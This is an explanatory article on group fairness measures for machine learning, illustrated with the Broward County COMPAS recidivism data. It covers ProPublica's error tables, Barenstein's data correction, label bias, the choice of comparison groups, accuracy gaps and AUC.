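# Group fairness measures for machine learning and the COMPAS recidivism case

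## The COMPAS score and the counts behind accuracy and error rates

Group fairness measures are statistics for checking whether a predictive model works as well for one protected group as for another. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which unequal treatment is suspect. The analyst takes a model's predictions and a record of what later happened, calculates the same rate for each group, and compares the results. The rate may be accuracy, the frequency of false alarms or of missed cases, or the share of positive or negative predictions that come true. A model can have the same rate for two groups on one measure and very different rates on another. Individual fairness instead requires a model to treat similar people alike, whatever groups they belong to. Testing for it requires an agreed way of measuring how similar two people are, while a group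 test requires only group labels, predictions and outcomes.

The best-known application of group fairness measures is to COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit American newsroom, published the COMPAS scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, together with their later criminal records. This allowed anyone to redo the calculations, and researchers have repeated and disputed them since.

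### The tool, its inputs and its present use

Tim Brennan, who taught statistics at the University of Colorado, founded Northpointe in 1989 with Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan. They designed COMPAS to improve on the Level of Service Inventory, an established Canadian instrument, and sold the company to a Toronto conglomerate in 2011. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the ProPublica article that opened the dispute, recounts this history. Northpointe has traded as equivant since January 2017.

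In Broward County, most defendants answered the COMPAS questionnaire when the jail booked them. The software turned each pretrial defendant's answers into at least three scores, for the risk of recidivism, violence and failing to appear in court. Each score runs from 1 to 10, and COMPAS labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to the article, the county used the scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain a defendant before trial. Most of the later argument concerns the recidivism score.

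According to the company, the questionnaire has many more items than the formula uses. *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a profile of the tool by the US Justice Department's Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse, lists 137 items and a completion time of 60 minutes. The items cover criminal history and the current charge, as well as family, friends, work, schooling, housing, recreation and attitudes. They include how many of the defendant's friends take drugs illegally and whether the defendant agrees with the statement "A hungry person has a right to steal".

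Most of this material is used to plan treatment and supervision. In January 2018, an article in the journal *Science Advances* described the risk model as having 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that nearly all of the 137 were "needs factors" and that the risk assessment "has six inputs only". Outsiders cannot check this because the company treats the calculation as proprietary, and its own descriptions are not fully consistent. It has described the general recidivism scale as based on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and signs of juvenile delinquency, but the day before *Machine Bias* appeared, it told the reporters that its formula included education and employment. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, a later paper in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, still puts the number of variables at "up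 to 137". The number matters to that paper's argument that entering answers by hand brings typing errors and missing data into the score. It matters much less to a test of group fairness, which needs the scores and the outcomes but not the formula.

Race is not among the 137 questions, but that does not make the score independent of race. Brennan told Angwin and colleagues that it is difficult to construct a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty, joblessness and social marginalisation, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy. An analyst therefore has to look at a tool's results, not just its inputs, to determine whether it treats groups equally.

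COMPAS is still in use in 2026, at least in California, where the Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists it as one of six high-risk systems that state agencies operate. The prison department reports that it uses COMPAS to identify needs, such as treatment for substance abuse, and to draw up a rehabilitation plan, which staff can override. Its primary predictor of reoffending is a separate tool, the California Static Risk Assessment, which relies on criminal record and on fixed facts such as age and gender. A year earlier the state had reported no high-risk systems, although the prisons had by then used COMPAS for years. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* reports that they have used it for a decade or more and describes its purpose as assigning recidivism scores to inmates, which fits poorly with the department's emphasis on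 needs.

Wisconsin's corrections staff completed 32,377 COMPAS assessments in the 2020 fiscal year, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *2020 Becky Young Community Corrections Report* (2020). The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider the scores at sentencing if warnings accompany them. These state figures do not cover Broward County, where current use of COMPAS is unconfirmed. The Broward results describe one county's pretrial defendants in 2013 and 2014, so they do not measure how COMPAS performs in a Californian prison today.

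### The dispute of 2016

In *Machine Bias*, published by ProPublica on 23 May 2016, Angwin and colleagues argued that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, chiefly because it had wrongly flagged them as future criminals at almost twice the rate for white defendants. Northpointe rejected the analysis in a letter to the reporters, and in July it published a full reply, arguing that a higher-risk rating was about as likely to prove correct for a black defendant as for a white one. Academic researchers then reanalyzed the same records and found that both claims could be true, because ProPublica had measured how COMPAS rated people who did not reoffend, while Northpointe had measured how often people with a given rating reoffended. The researchers also proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot in general be equal across groups on both measures.

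### The two-by-two table

Both positions rest on the same table of predictions and outcomes. To build it, ProPublica dropped everyone with less than two years of follow-up, which left 7,214 defendants. COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10 rather than a yes-or-no prediction, so ProPublica counted scores of 5 and above, the medium and high scores, as "higher risk". It based this cut-off on a remark in Northpointe's guide for practitioners that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The outcome was recidivism, defined as a new recorded offence within two years of scoring, so the table covers arrests and charges but excludes crimes that were never recorded.

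| Defendants | Outcome within two years | Low (1–4) | Higher risk (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Did not reoffend | 2,681 | 1,282 | 3,963 |
| All | Reoffended | 1,216 | 2,035 | 3,251 |
| Black | Did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black | Reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White | Did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White | Reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The totals are sums of ProPublica's counts. Black and white defendants make up 6,150 of the 7,214, and the sheriff's office recorded the other 1,064 as Hispanic, Asian, Native American or "other".

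Statisticians name the four cells with terms from medical testing. "Positive" means that the test flagged the person, here as higher risk, not that the result is good. Among all defendants there were 2,035 true positives (higher risk, and reoffended), 2,681 true negatives (low risk, and did not reoffend), 1,282 false positives (higher risk, but did not reoffend) and 1,216 false negatives (low risk, but reoffended).

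*Machine Bias* opens with one person from each of the error cells. Police arrested an 18-year-old black woman with a juvenile record of misdemeanours over a bicycle and a scooter worth $80 in all. She received a high-risk rating and had no new charges two years later. A white man with convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery was arrested for shoplifting $86.35 worth of tools. He received a low-risk rating and later burgled a warehouse, for which he was serving eight years. The reporters picked the pair for its contrast. Any imperfect tool will produce such pairs, so we need the counts to know how common each error is.

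Each basic rate divides one part of the table by another. The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome being predicted occurs, whatever the model predicted. Here, 3,251 of 7,214 defendants reoffended, or 45.1%. Accuracy is the share of the group that the model classifies correctly. The two cells for correct predictions hold 2,681 and 2,035 people, or 4,716 in all, so accuracy is 65.4%. Accuracy is hard to interpret without the base rate, because a rule that called every defendant low risk would have been right about the 54.9% who did not reoffend.

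The two error rates run along the rows, from outcome back to prediction. The false positive rate is the share classed as positive among people for whom the outcome does not occur: 1,282 of the 3,963 who did not reoffend, or 32.3%. The false negative rate is the share classed as negative among people for whom the outcome occurs: 1,216 of 3,251 reoffenders, or 37.4%. Accuracy is a weighted average of success on the two rows, with the base rate supplying the weights:

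accuracy = (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate) + base rate × (1 − false negative rate)

For all defendants, accuracy is 0.549 × 0.677 + 0.451 × 0.626, which again gives 0.654. Many different mixtures of the two errors can therefore produce the same accuracy, and the measure gives equal weight to a needless detention and a missed reoffender.

Predictive values are calculated within each column, among people who received the same prediction. The positive predictive value is the share of people classed as positive for whom the outcome occurs. Of the 3,317 defendants rated higher risk, 2,035 reoffended, or 61.4%. The negative predictive value is the share of people rated low risk who did not reoffend, which was 2,681 of 3,897, or 68.8%.

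These measures are easy to confuse, and the original coverage was not always clear. ProPublica wrote that the score "correctly predicted an offender's recidivism 61 percent of the time", which sounds like accuracy but is the positive predictive value. The article itself is clearer, giving 61% as the share of those "deemed likely to re-offend" whom police later arrested. Readers can tell which rate a report is using by its denominator. The 1,282 false positives are 17.8% of all defendants, 32.3% of those who did not reoffend and 38.6% of those rated higher risk.

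The base rate links the row rates to the column rates. COMPAS rated 62.6% of reoffenders and 32.3% of other defendants higher risk, so that rating was 1.94 times as common among reoffenders. This ratio is called the positive likelihood ratio. Without considering the score, the odds that a defendant will reoffend are 3,251 to 3,963, or 0.82. Multiplying these odds by 1.94 gives 1.59, the odds among defendants rated higher risk (2,035 to 1,282). If the base rate were lower and the two error rates stayed the same, the odds among defendants rated higher risk and the positive predictive value would both be lower.

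All of these figures except the base rate also depend on the cut-off, and a ten-point score allows nine possible cut-offs. If ProPublica had drawn its line between 7 and 8, everyone with a medium score would have moved from the higher-risk column to the low-risk one, so the false positive rate could only have fallen and the false negative rate could only have risen. Readers therefore cannot check a reported error rate without knowing the cut-off.

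The arithmetic does not depend on how the score was produced. A deep neural network, for example, is a program that passes its input through many layers of simple calculations. These calculations use millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Anyone who can run the network on cases with known outcomes and convert its output to a yes or a no can fill in the same four cells without understanding what happens in the layers.

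## Choosing the people, the groups and the outcome to test

To fill in its table, ProPublica had to decide whose scores to include, what counted as reoffending and how to sort defendants by race. Each decision affected the counts, and one led to a mistake that apparently nobody pointed out in print for three years.

### How ProPublica assembled the records

ProPublica made a public records request to the Broward County Sheriff's Office and received the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. Some were assessed at parole, probation or other stages. Because the county used COMPAS mainly before trial, the reporters kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial. A test should cover the people whose scores officials actually use, since a tool may work differently on people already serving a sentence.

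The scores came without records of what the defendants did next. The reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, covering the period through 1 April 2016, and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Researchers at Florida State University had used the same technique in 2010 to validate COMPAS in the county. Clerks sometimes enter names and dates wrongly, so some defendants were matched to the wrong criminal record. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found 15 errors, a rate of 3.75% with a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. This overall rate does not show whether mismatches were more common in one group than in another.

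The reporters next linked each score to the arrest that had prompted it by looking for a case with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the assessment. They removed people for whom they found none. They counted an offence as recidivism if it led to a jail booking and took place after the crime behind the original assessment. Traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal ordinances and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count. The two-year limit came from Northpointe's guide, which describes the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanour or felony within two years.

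ProPublica then used different samples for different analyses. Its regression compared the scores of black and white defendants with similar records. This required details of the current charge, and the sample was 6,172 people. The error table required only a score and an outcome, so it included 7,214. A survival analysis, which follows each person until a new offence or the end of the records, covered 10,314, and the regression for violent recidivism covered 4,020. Two studies of "the COMPAS data" may therefore describe different sets of people.

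### The missing cut-off date

The records stopped on 1 April 2016, so anyone screened after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. A two-year recidivism rate should leave all of these people out. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, showed that ProPublica left out only those who did not reoffend, because its rule kept anyone who had two years of follow-up or had reoffended within two years. For example, if two defendants were screened in October 2014 and only one was arrested again that December, ProPublica's table included only the defendant with the new arrest.

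Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission who did the work independently, found the problem by plotting defendants by screening date. The file contained 998 people screened after the cut-off, all of them reoffenders. Removing them reduces the number of reoffenders from 3,251 to 2,253 and the recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The table below compares ProPublica's figures with the corrected ones, rounded to whole percentages.

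| Measure | All defendants | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45% → 36% | 51% → 43% | 39% → 30% |
| False positive rate | 32% → 32% | 45% → 45% | 23% → 23% |
| False negative rate | 37% → 37% | 28% → 28% | 48% → 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% → 52% | 63% → 55% | 59% → 49% |
| Negative predictive value | 69% → 76% | 65% → 73% | 71% → 78% |
| Accuracy | 65% → 66% | 64% → 62% | 67% → 69% |

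The false positive rate cannot change, because it is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate is calculated among reoffenders, so removing the 998 could have changed it if their scores had been unusually high or low. But COMPAS rated 37.6% of them low risk, compared with 37.3% of the other reoffenders, so the rate barely changes.

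Predictive values do change, because they depend on the base rate. The correction removes 623 defendants rated higher risk, all of whom reoffended, so the positive predictive value falls from 61.4% to 52.4% (1,412 of 2,694). It also removes 375 reoffenders who were wrongly rated low risk, which raises the negative predictive value.

Removing reoffenders hardly changes COMPAS's accuracy for all defendants together, as Barenstein notes, but it increases the difference in accuracy between black and white defendants from 3.2 to 6.5 percentage points. Accuracy falls for black defendants because COMPAS correctly classified 72% of those who reoffended but only 55% of those who did not. It rises for white defendants because COMPAS did much better on those who did not reoffend than on those who did.

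ProPublica's main finding, the difference in error rates, still holds after the correction. Northpointe used the same file in its reply without noticing the problem, so for both races the positive predictive values it relied on in its defence were too high and the negative predictive values too low. Barenstein also found that the two-year files omit, without explanation, the last 756 people in the original numbering, many of whom had enough follow-up to qualify. He left them out too, to keep his sample comparable with ProPublica's.

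The same check is useful for any data that record outcomes over time. If the share of positive outcomes jumps among the people who entered last, the analyst has probably applied different follow-up rules to people with different outcomes.

### Arrests as a stand-in for crimes

Even with the right dates, the Broward data record only what one county's authorities knew about. The *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet*, a structured description of the files for researchers, notes that an offence committed outside Broward County does not count as recidivism. It also notes that the two-year follow-up period starts at screening, and that a defendant in custody has less opportunity to reoffend. But ProPublica allowed for time in jail and prison when deciding which non-reoffenders had enough follow-up.

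Whether the records are equally complete for every group matters more for a fairness test. In machine learning, the outcome a model tries to predict is called the label, and error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups is called label bias. Police do not find out about every crime, and they sometimes arrest people who have committed none. If they patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, people who reoffend there are more likely to be recorded as reoffenders than people who reoffend elsewhere.

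A made-up example shows how counting new arrests instead of new offences affects the measures. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 400 commit a new offence. In both groups, a score flags 240 of those 400 and 180 of the other 600, so it works equally well for each. Suppose also that police arrest 80% of the offenders in group A but only 50% in group B, whatever their scores. Of the 420 people flagged in each group, 192 in group A and 120 in group B will have a new arrest. The positive predictive value will appear to be 46% for group A and 29% for group B, although it is actually 57% for both. The false positive rate will appear to be 34% for group A and 38% for group B, although it is actually 30% for both.

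An analyst who has only the arrest records cannot tell this case from one in which police catch every offender, fewer people in group B reoffend, and the score really does work worse for that group. Both cases produce the same four counts for each group. Every group fairness measure that uses outcomes is calculated from those counts, so none of them can distinguish the two cases. Unequal policing can also hide a real difference in how well the score works for each group.

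Comparing COMPAS with other risk tools does not solve the problem. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) note that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also treat arrests as crimes. They warn that such agreement can give "a false sense of security", because all the tools may share the same error.

Evidence of label bias has to come from outside the arrest records. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), report that researchers in other fields have added people's own accounts of their offending, which makes the measurement more accurate. They also cite research showing that arrest rates for violent crime, which some had proposed as an unbiased measure, still vary with features of the offence, including race. Where no better data exist, an analyst can assume various amounts of label bias, recalculate the rates under each, and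 report how much bias would overturn the conclusion. Nobody knows the true amount in Broward County, so this method gives a range of possible answers.

The recorded outcome may also be the wrong one for the decision. American courts accept few grounds for detaining a defendant before trial, chiefly the risk of flight and of violent crime. ProPublica's main outcome also covers non-violent offences, and its two years of follow-up often run past the end of the case. Bao and colleagues treat arrests after the case closes as errors in the outcome, since a pretrial tool is meant to cover only the pretrial period. However, Northpointe itself gave two years as the period for the recidivism score. ProPublica's outcome is therefore reasonable for testing the company's claim about the score, but less suitable for judging whether courts should use the score in a pretrial hearing.

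Policing also affects the inputs, because risk tools use past arrests and convictions. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that she learned little about a black man from three past arrests, since police there arrested black men "all the time for trivial things", whereas three arrests of a white man suggested something serious. If a tool counts both histories the same way and later arrests follow the same pattern, the arrest records will seem to confirm its predictions.

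### Which groups to compare

The Broward data use the race that the sheriff's office recorded for each defendant. Bao and colleagues object that the office's categories treat Hispanic as a race, whereas the US census treats it as an ethnicity that people of any race may have. The office also has no category for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Bao and colleagues cite a study of other criminal justice records in which officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people recorded as black. Such errors put people in the wrong group when groups are compared, and the analyst usually has no way of finding them.

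The choice of comparison group also affects the measured gap, even when the scores and outcomes stay the same. ProPublica compared black defendants with white defendants, but many later studies compare black defendants with everyone else. In ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate is 23.5% for white defendants and 22.0% for all defendants who are not black. The false negative rate is 47.7% for white defendants and 50.7% for the wider group. Using the wider group makes the gap with black defendants slightly larger here on both measures.

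A two-way split also hides smaller groups. Hispanic defendants received little attention in the original dispute. In *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), Hamilton compared them with all other defendants using the same ProPublica data, with samples of 6,172 people for general recidivism and 4,020 for violent recidivism. Hispanic defendants had lower scores on average, and their reoffending rate was 20% lower than that of other defendants for any offence and 41% lower for violent offences.

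Hamilton found that the scores predicted reoffending less well for Hispanic defendants. Of those with a high score for general recidivism, 57% reoffended, compared with 75% of other defendants with a high score. Hispanic defendants in the high band reoffended at only a slightly higher rate than those in the medium band, and the difference was not statistically significant. When she set the cut-off between medium and high, COMPAS identified 14% of Hispanic reoffenders, less than half the share it identified among other reoffenders. In a regression, each additional point on the scale raised the odds of reoffending by less for Hispanic defendants, even after she adjusted for age, gender and prior offences.

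ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which measure to use, but Hamilton argues that the choice makes no difference for Hispanic defendants, because COMPAS had both a lower detection rate and a lower positive predictive value for them. This means that more Hispanic reoffenders received a lenient rating, and that more of the Hispanic defendants flagged as likely to reoffend did not.

Some of her percentages, such as 57% and 75%, are probably too high because she used ProPublica's two-year samples, which contain too many reoffenders. More than half of the defendants in her comparison group were black, and the gap might be smaller against white defendants alone. Her results for violence rest on few people. The sample had at most 643 Hispanic defendants, spread over ten scores, and violent reoffending was uncommon in every group. It is therefore only weak evidence of a failure in the tool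 that no Hispanic defendant with the top violence score went on to commit a recorded violent offence. Her finding that scores were less closely linked to general recidivism for Hispanic defendants is better supported.

### The Broward data as a standard test set

Researchers soon also began using ProPublica's files as a benchmark, a shared dataset for comparing their methods. In 2019, Barenstein described them as perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a doctoral thesis on the reliability of machine learning, lists them among the three most common in fairness research.

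In much of this work, researchers train a new model on the Broward data to predict who will reoffend, rather than testing COMPAS itself. They apply a technique meant to make the new model's predictions fairer and report how much the gap between groups narrows. Other studies do examine the COMPAS scores. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses them to demonstrate a way of estimating how race affects a score directly and through other factors. Researchers were still running experiments on COMPAS data in 2026, when Kher, Do and colleagues proposed a method for choosing among several models while cases are still arriving, in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*. Their main experiments used other data, including comments that 56 language models had classified as toxic or harmless, and COMPAS appeared only in an appendix.

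Bao and colleagues, who include specialists in criminal justice as well as computer scientists, argue that researchers should stop using the COMPAS data as a general-purpose example. They object that benchmark papers treat recorded arrests as the truth about who reoffended. If those records are biased, a method that equalises error rates measured against them may leave the real error rates unequal. Researchers who do not know criminal justice also make basic mistakes. One of them had reviewed several papers that treated a high-risk rating as the desirable result for a defendant, because the data code it as "positive".

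They also dispute that fairer predictions produce a fairer court. Judges decide how to use a score and often depart from it, and some studies suggest that they do so more often for black defendants. A paper that only changes the predictions has not measured any effect on who goes to jail.

Bao and colleagues think researchers keep using data with such well-known faults because of the way computer science research is published. Conference reviewers expect new methods to be tested in the same way as earlier ones, and authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment in response to reviews. The Broward data are free, concern real people and include race. Once an influential paper has used them, later authors take a risk by leaving them out. Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations for authors who only need to show that a method works. They do not want researchers to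 abandon criminal justice data, but encourage them to work with people who know how courts collect and use the data.

Some researchers accept most of this criticism and use the data anyway. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) presents an improvement on a method whose inventors had demonstrated it on COMPAS, and uses the same data so that readers can compare the two. It presents its results only as a technical comparison and states that the data contain no reliable ground truth. Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations*, also acknowledge the criticism and say they use the data only for comparison with previous work. They tested their method on the common two-way split by race and on the separate racial categories.

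This defence is valid but limited. If two methods are applied to the same records and one produces a smaller gap at the same accuracy, the result is informative about the methods even if the outcomes are biased. But the comparison works only if both studies use the same sample, racial categories and cut-off, and in practice these vary. According to the COMPAS datasheet, ProPublica's files have not changed since 2017, so anyone who downloads them still gets the 998 extra reoffenders.

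Chance can also produce an apparent improvement. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* reports that when many models were trained on the data, their error rates for each group differed radically from one model to the next. When the models were combined, false positive rates differed between groups by only 1.8 to 3 percentage points, well below what much of the literature reports. A paper that compares a handful of individual models may therefore credit a fairness technique with an improvement that came from randomness in training. This finding applies to newly trained models, not to the gap that ProPublica measured, because the COMPAS scores in the file are fixed.

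*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, concludes that the Broward data were extremely useful for drawing attention to the subject but have several limitations as an all-purpose benchmark. They remain good evidence of how the scores of pretrial defendants in one county related to later recorded offences there, which is the question ProPublica collected them to answer. They cannot show how often those defendants broke the law. If a new method narrows a gap between groups on these records, it is worth trying on data from the place where someone intends to use it.

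## Comparing a group's accuracy with overall accuracy

The simplest group fairness measure uses only accuracy. The analyst calculates it for one group, calculates it again for everyone in the test, and subtracts:

accuracy gap = accuracy on the group − overall accuracy

A negative gap means the model is right less often for the group than for the whole test population. In ProPublica's table, COMPAS correctly classified 2,359 of 3,696 black defendants (63.8%) and 1,644 of 2,454 white defendants (67.0%), compared with 65.4% of all defendants. Calculated from unrounded accuracies, the accuracy gap is −1.5 percentage points for black defendants and +1.6 points for white defendants.

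The figures ProPublica published, 61% overall, 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, are positive predictive values. Quoting them as accuracy makes COMPAS look more accurate for black defendants, when it was actually more accurate for white defendants.

### Variants of the measure

Researchers compare accuracies in several ways, and the size of the result depends on the method. The table shows the main variants for black defendants in the Broward data.

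| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Group minus overall | 63.8% − 65.4% | −1.5 points |
| Group minus everyone else | 63.8% − 67.0% | −3.2 points |
| Group minus one other group (white) | 63.8% − 67.0% | −3.2 points |
| Ratio of accuracies (black to white) | 63.8 ÷ 67.0 | 0.95 |
| Ratio of error shares (black to white) | 36.2 ÷ 33.0 | 1.10 |
| Largest minus smallest group accuracy | 67.0% − 63.8% | 3.2 points |

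Overall accuracy is a convenient reference when there are many groups to check, because each can be compared with the same figure. *Fairpriori* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of comparison to search for subgroups that a deep neural network treats badly. The program calculates a chosen measure for each combination of traits, such as Asian and male, and subtracts the value for the whole dataset. To keep the search fast, it builds the combinations one trait at a time and drops any that too few people share.

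If the question concerns a single protected group, it is clearer to compare that group with everyone else. Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, say a model satisfies "overall accuracy equality" if its accuracy on the group and its accuracy on everyone else differ by no more than a set tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary because two groups almost never have exactly the same accuracy, but Yuan and Wang leave its size to the auditor. With several groups, all the accuracies must be equal within a tolerance.

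The ratio of error rates is most useful when a model is nearly always right. If it is right for 99% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio of accuracies is only 1.01, but the second group's error rate is twice as high. *Exploring Equality* (Lee and Sayer, 2025) lists both an error difference and an error ratio. Each group's errors should be divided by that group's own size, but the paper's formulas divide them by the combined size of the two groups. On the Broward counts, that would turn a difference of 3.2 percentage points into one of 8.6, because the file contains more black defendants than white ones.

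Subtracting the smallest group accuracy from the largest gives one figure for any number of groups. Kher and colleagues apply the same subtraction to a different measure, the share of people classed as positive, across five racial groups in Californian income data. The difference depends only on the two most extreme groups, so a very small group can produce a large difference by chance. Some researchers report only the smallest group accuracy, called the worst-group accuracy.

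### The effect of a group's size

Overall accuracy includes the group being tested, so subtracting it partly compares the group with itself. Let *p* be the group's share of the test population, *a* the accuracy on the group and *r* the accuracy on everyone else. Then:

overall accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

accuracy gap = *a* − overall accuracy = (1 − *p*) × (*a* − *r*)

The gap is therefore the difference between the group and everyone else, multiplied by everyone else's share of the population. Black defendants make up 51.2% of ProPublica's table. COMPAS was right for 63.8% of them and for 67.0% of everyone else (2,357 of 3,518), a difference of 3.2 points. Multiplying this by 0.488 gives the gap of 1.5 points. White defendants make up 34.0% of the table. COMPAS was right for 64.5% of everyone else (3,072 of 4,760), which is 2.5 points lower than for white defendants. Multiplying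 this by 0.660 gives the gap of 1.6 points.

This makes accuracy gaps from different places hard to compare. Suppose COMPAS were as accurate in another county as in Broward, both for black defendants and for everyone else, but only 10% of that county's defendants were black. The gap for black defendants there would be −2.9 points, nearly twice the Broward figure, although the tool was no less accurate for them. An analyst who reports the gap should also give the group's share of defendants, or instead report the difference between the group's accuracy and everyone else's.

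### Errors that cancel

Accuracy also combines two kinds of error that have very different consequences for a defendant. A group's accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on people who did not reoffend and on people who did, weighted by the group's base rate of reoffending. For black defendants this is 0.486 × 0.552 + 0.514 × 0.720, or 63.8%. For white defendants it is 0.606 × 0.765 + 0.394 × 0.523, or 67.0%. The totals are close even though COMPAS was more accurate for black defendants than for white defendants among those who reoffended, and less accurate among those who did not.

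Counting errors as a share of everyone in each group shows that the differences between black and white defendants partly cancel. COMPAS wrongly rated 21.8% of all black defendants higher risk, compared with 14.2% of all white defendants, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. It wrongly rated 14.4% of all black defendants low risk, compared with 18.8% of all white defendants, a difference of 4.4 points in the other direction. Subtracting 4.4 from 7.6 leaves the 3.2-point difference in accuracy.

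How much the differences in error rates cancel out depends on the base rates, because they determine how many people are at risk of each error. If each race's error rates stayed the same but 52% of both groups reoffended, accuracy would be 63.9% for both. If 60% of both groups reoffended, COMPAS would be about 3 points more accurate for black defendants. Barenstein's correction lowers both base rates, which is why it doubles the difference in accuracy.

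A small accuracy gap can also hide large differences in how often a given prediction is correct. Yuan and Wang tested a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the Broward records and compared women with men. Its accuracy differed by only 0.8 points between the sexes, but its positive and negative predictive values each differed by 17 points.

For the same reason, equal accuracy is a doubtful target for training. Lee and Sayer trained a neural network on the Broward data with a penalty for unequal performance by race. The usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly, but accuracy jumps whenever a prediction flips from wrong to right. Lee and Sayer therefore penalised differences in cross-entropy, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the outcomes. They reported fairer results, but also that training was volatile and took many attempts.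 By their own account, COMPAS already had similar accuracy for black and white defendants, and the complaint was about the kinds of error it made. A penalty on differences in accuracy does not address that complaint directly, since a network can reduce the penalty while its false positives and false negatives remain unequal by race.

### Accuracy without a cut-off

All these figures depend on counting scores of 5 and above as higher risk. The AUC (area under the curve) does not require a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with a tie usually counting as half. A score that ranks people at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that puts every reoffender above every non-reoffender has an AUC of 1.

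ProPublica's table contains 3,251 reoffenders and 3,963 others, which makes almost 12.9 million pairs of one reoffender and one other person. If we know only whether each person was rated low or higher risk, the reoffender has the higher rating in 42% of pairs and the lower rating in 12%, and the other 46% are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.65. The full ten-point scale separates many of the tied pairs. Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not depend on the base rate, because every pair has one person of each kind.

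In its July 2016 reply to ProPublica, Northpointe reported an AUC of 0.69 for both black and white defendants and called the result "accuracy equity". ProPublica had already found similar concordance for the two groups, at 62.3% for black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants. Concordance is a statistic related to AUC, for data that follow people over time. It is the share of pairs of defendants in which the one who reoffended had the higher rating. ProPublica's figures are lower than Northpointe's partly because they use only the low, medium and high bands. When ProPublica used the ten-point scores, concordance for all defendants together rose from 63.6% to 66.4%. Northpointe's 2009 study had found 67% for black defendants and 69% for white defendants.

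Both sides agreed that COMPAS ranked people about equally well within each race. It could still have treated the races unequally, because a group's AUC compares its members only with one another. Suppose someone added two points to every black defendant's score and let the scale run to 12. The order of black defendants would stay the same, and so would their AUC, but many more of them would be above the cut-off. Two groups can therefore have equal AUCs and very unequal false positive rates.

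AUCs can be equal across groups and still be low. ProPublica quoted a rule of thumb from Northpointe's 2009 study that an AUC of 0.70 or above usually indicates satisfactory accuracy, and 0.60 to 0.70 indicates "low to moderate" accuracy. All the Broward figures above, including Northpointe's own, fall in the 0.60 to 0.70 range.

### What 65% accuracy is worth

Tossing a coin for each defendant would be about 50% accurate for every group, so it would satisfy overall accuracy equality. An analyst therefore needs a standard for the level of accuracy as well as for the gap between groups.

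One way to judge COMPAS's accuracy for a group is to compare it with the best rule that makes the same prediction for everyone in that group. In ProPublica's table, that rule would label all black defendants higher risk and be right for 51.4% of them, and label all white defendants low risk and be right for 60.6%. COMPAS is more accurate than the rule by 12.4 percentage points for black defendants and 6.4 points for white defendants. By this standard, it improves predictions more for black defendants, even though it is less accurate for them, because white defendants' outcomes were easier to guess without it.

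Correcting the data makes COMPAS's improvement over calling everyone low risk much smaller. Without the extra reoffenders, that rule would be right for 63.8% of all defendants, and COMPAS was right for 65.8%. For white defendants, COMPAS was right slightly less often than the rule, because fewer than half of those it rated higher risk reoffended. The scores still help to rank defendants, but at this cut-off they hardly increase the number of correct predictions.

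COMPAS can also be compared with human judgement. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested it against 400 people with little or no experience of criminal justice. They recruited the participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right. On average they were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple linear model using only age and the number of previous convictions was nearly equivalent to COMPAS. They concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than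 untrained people.

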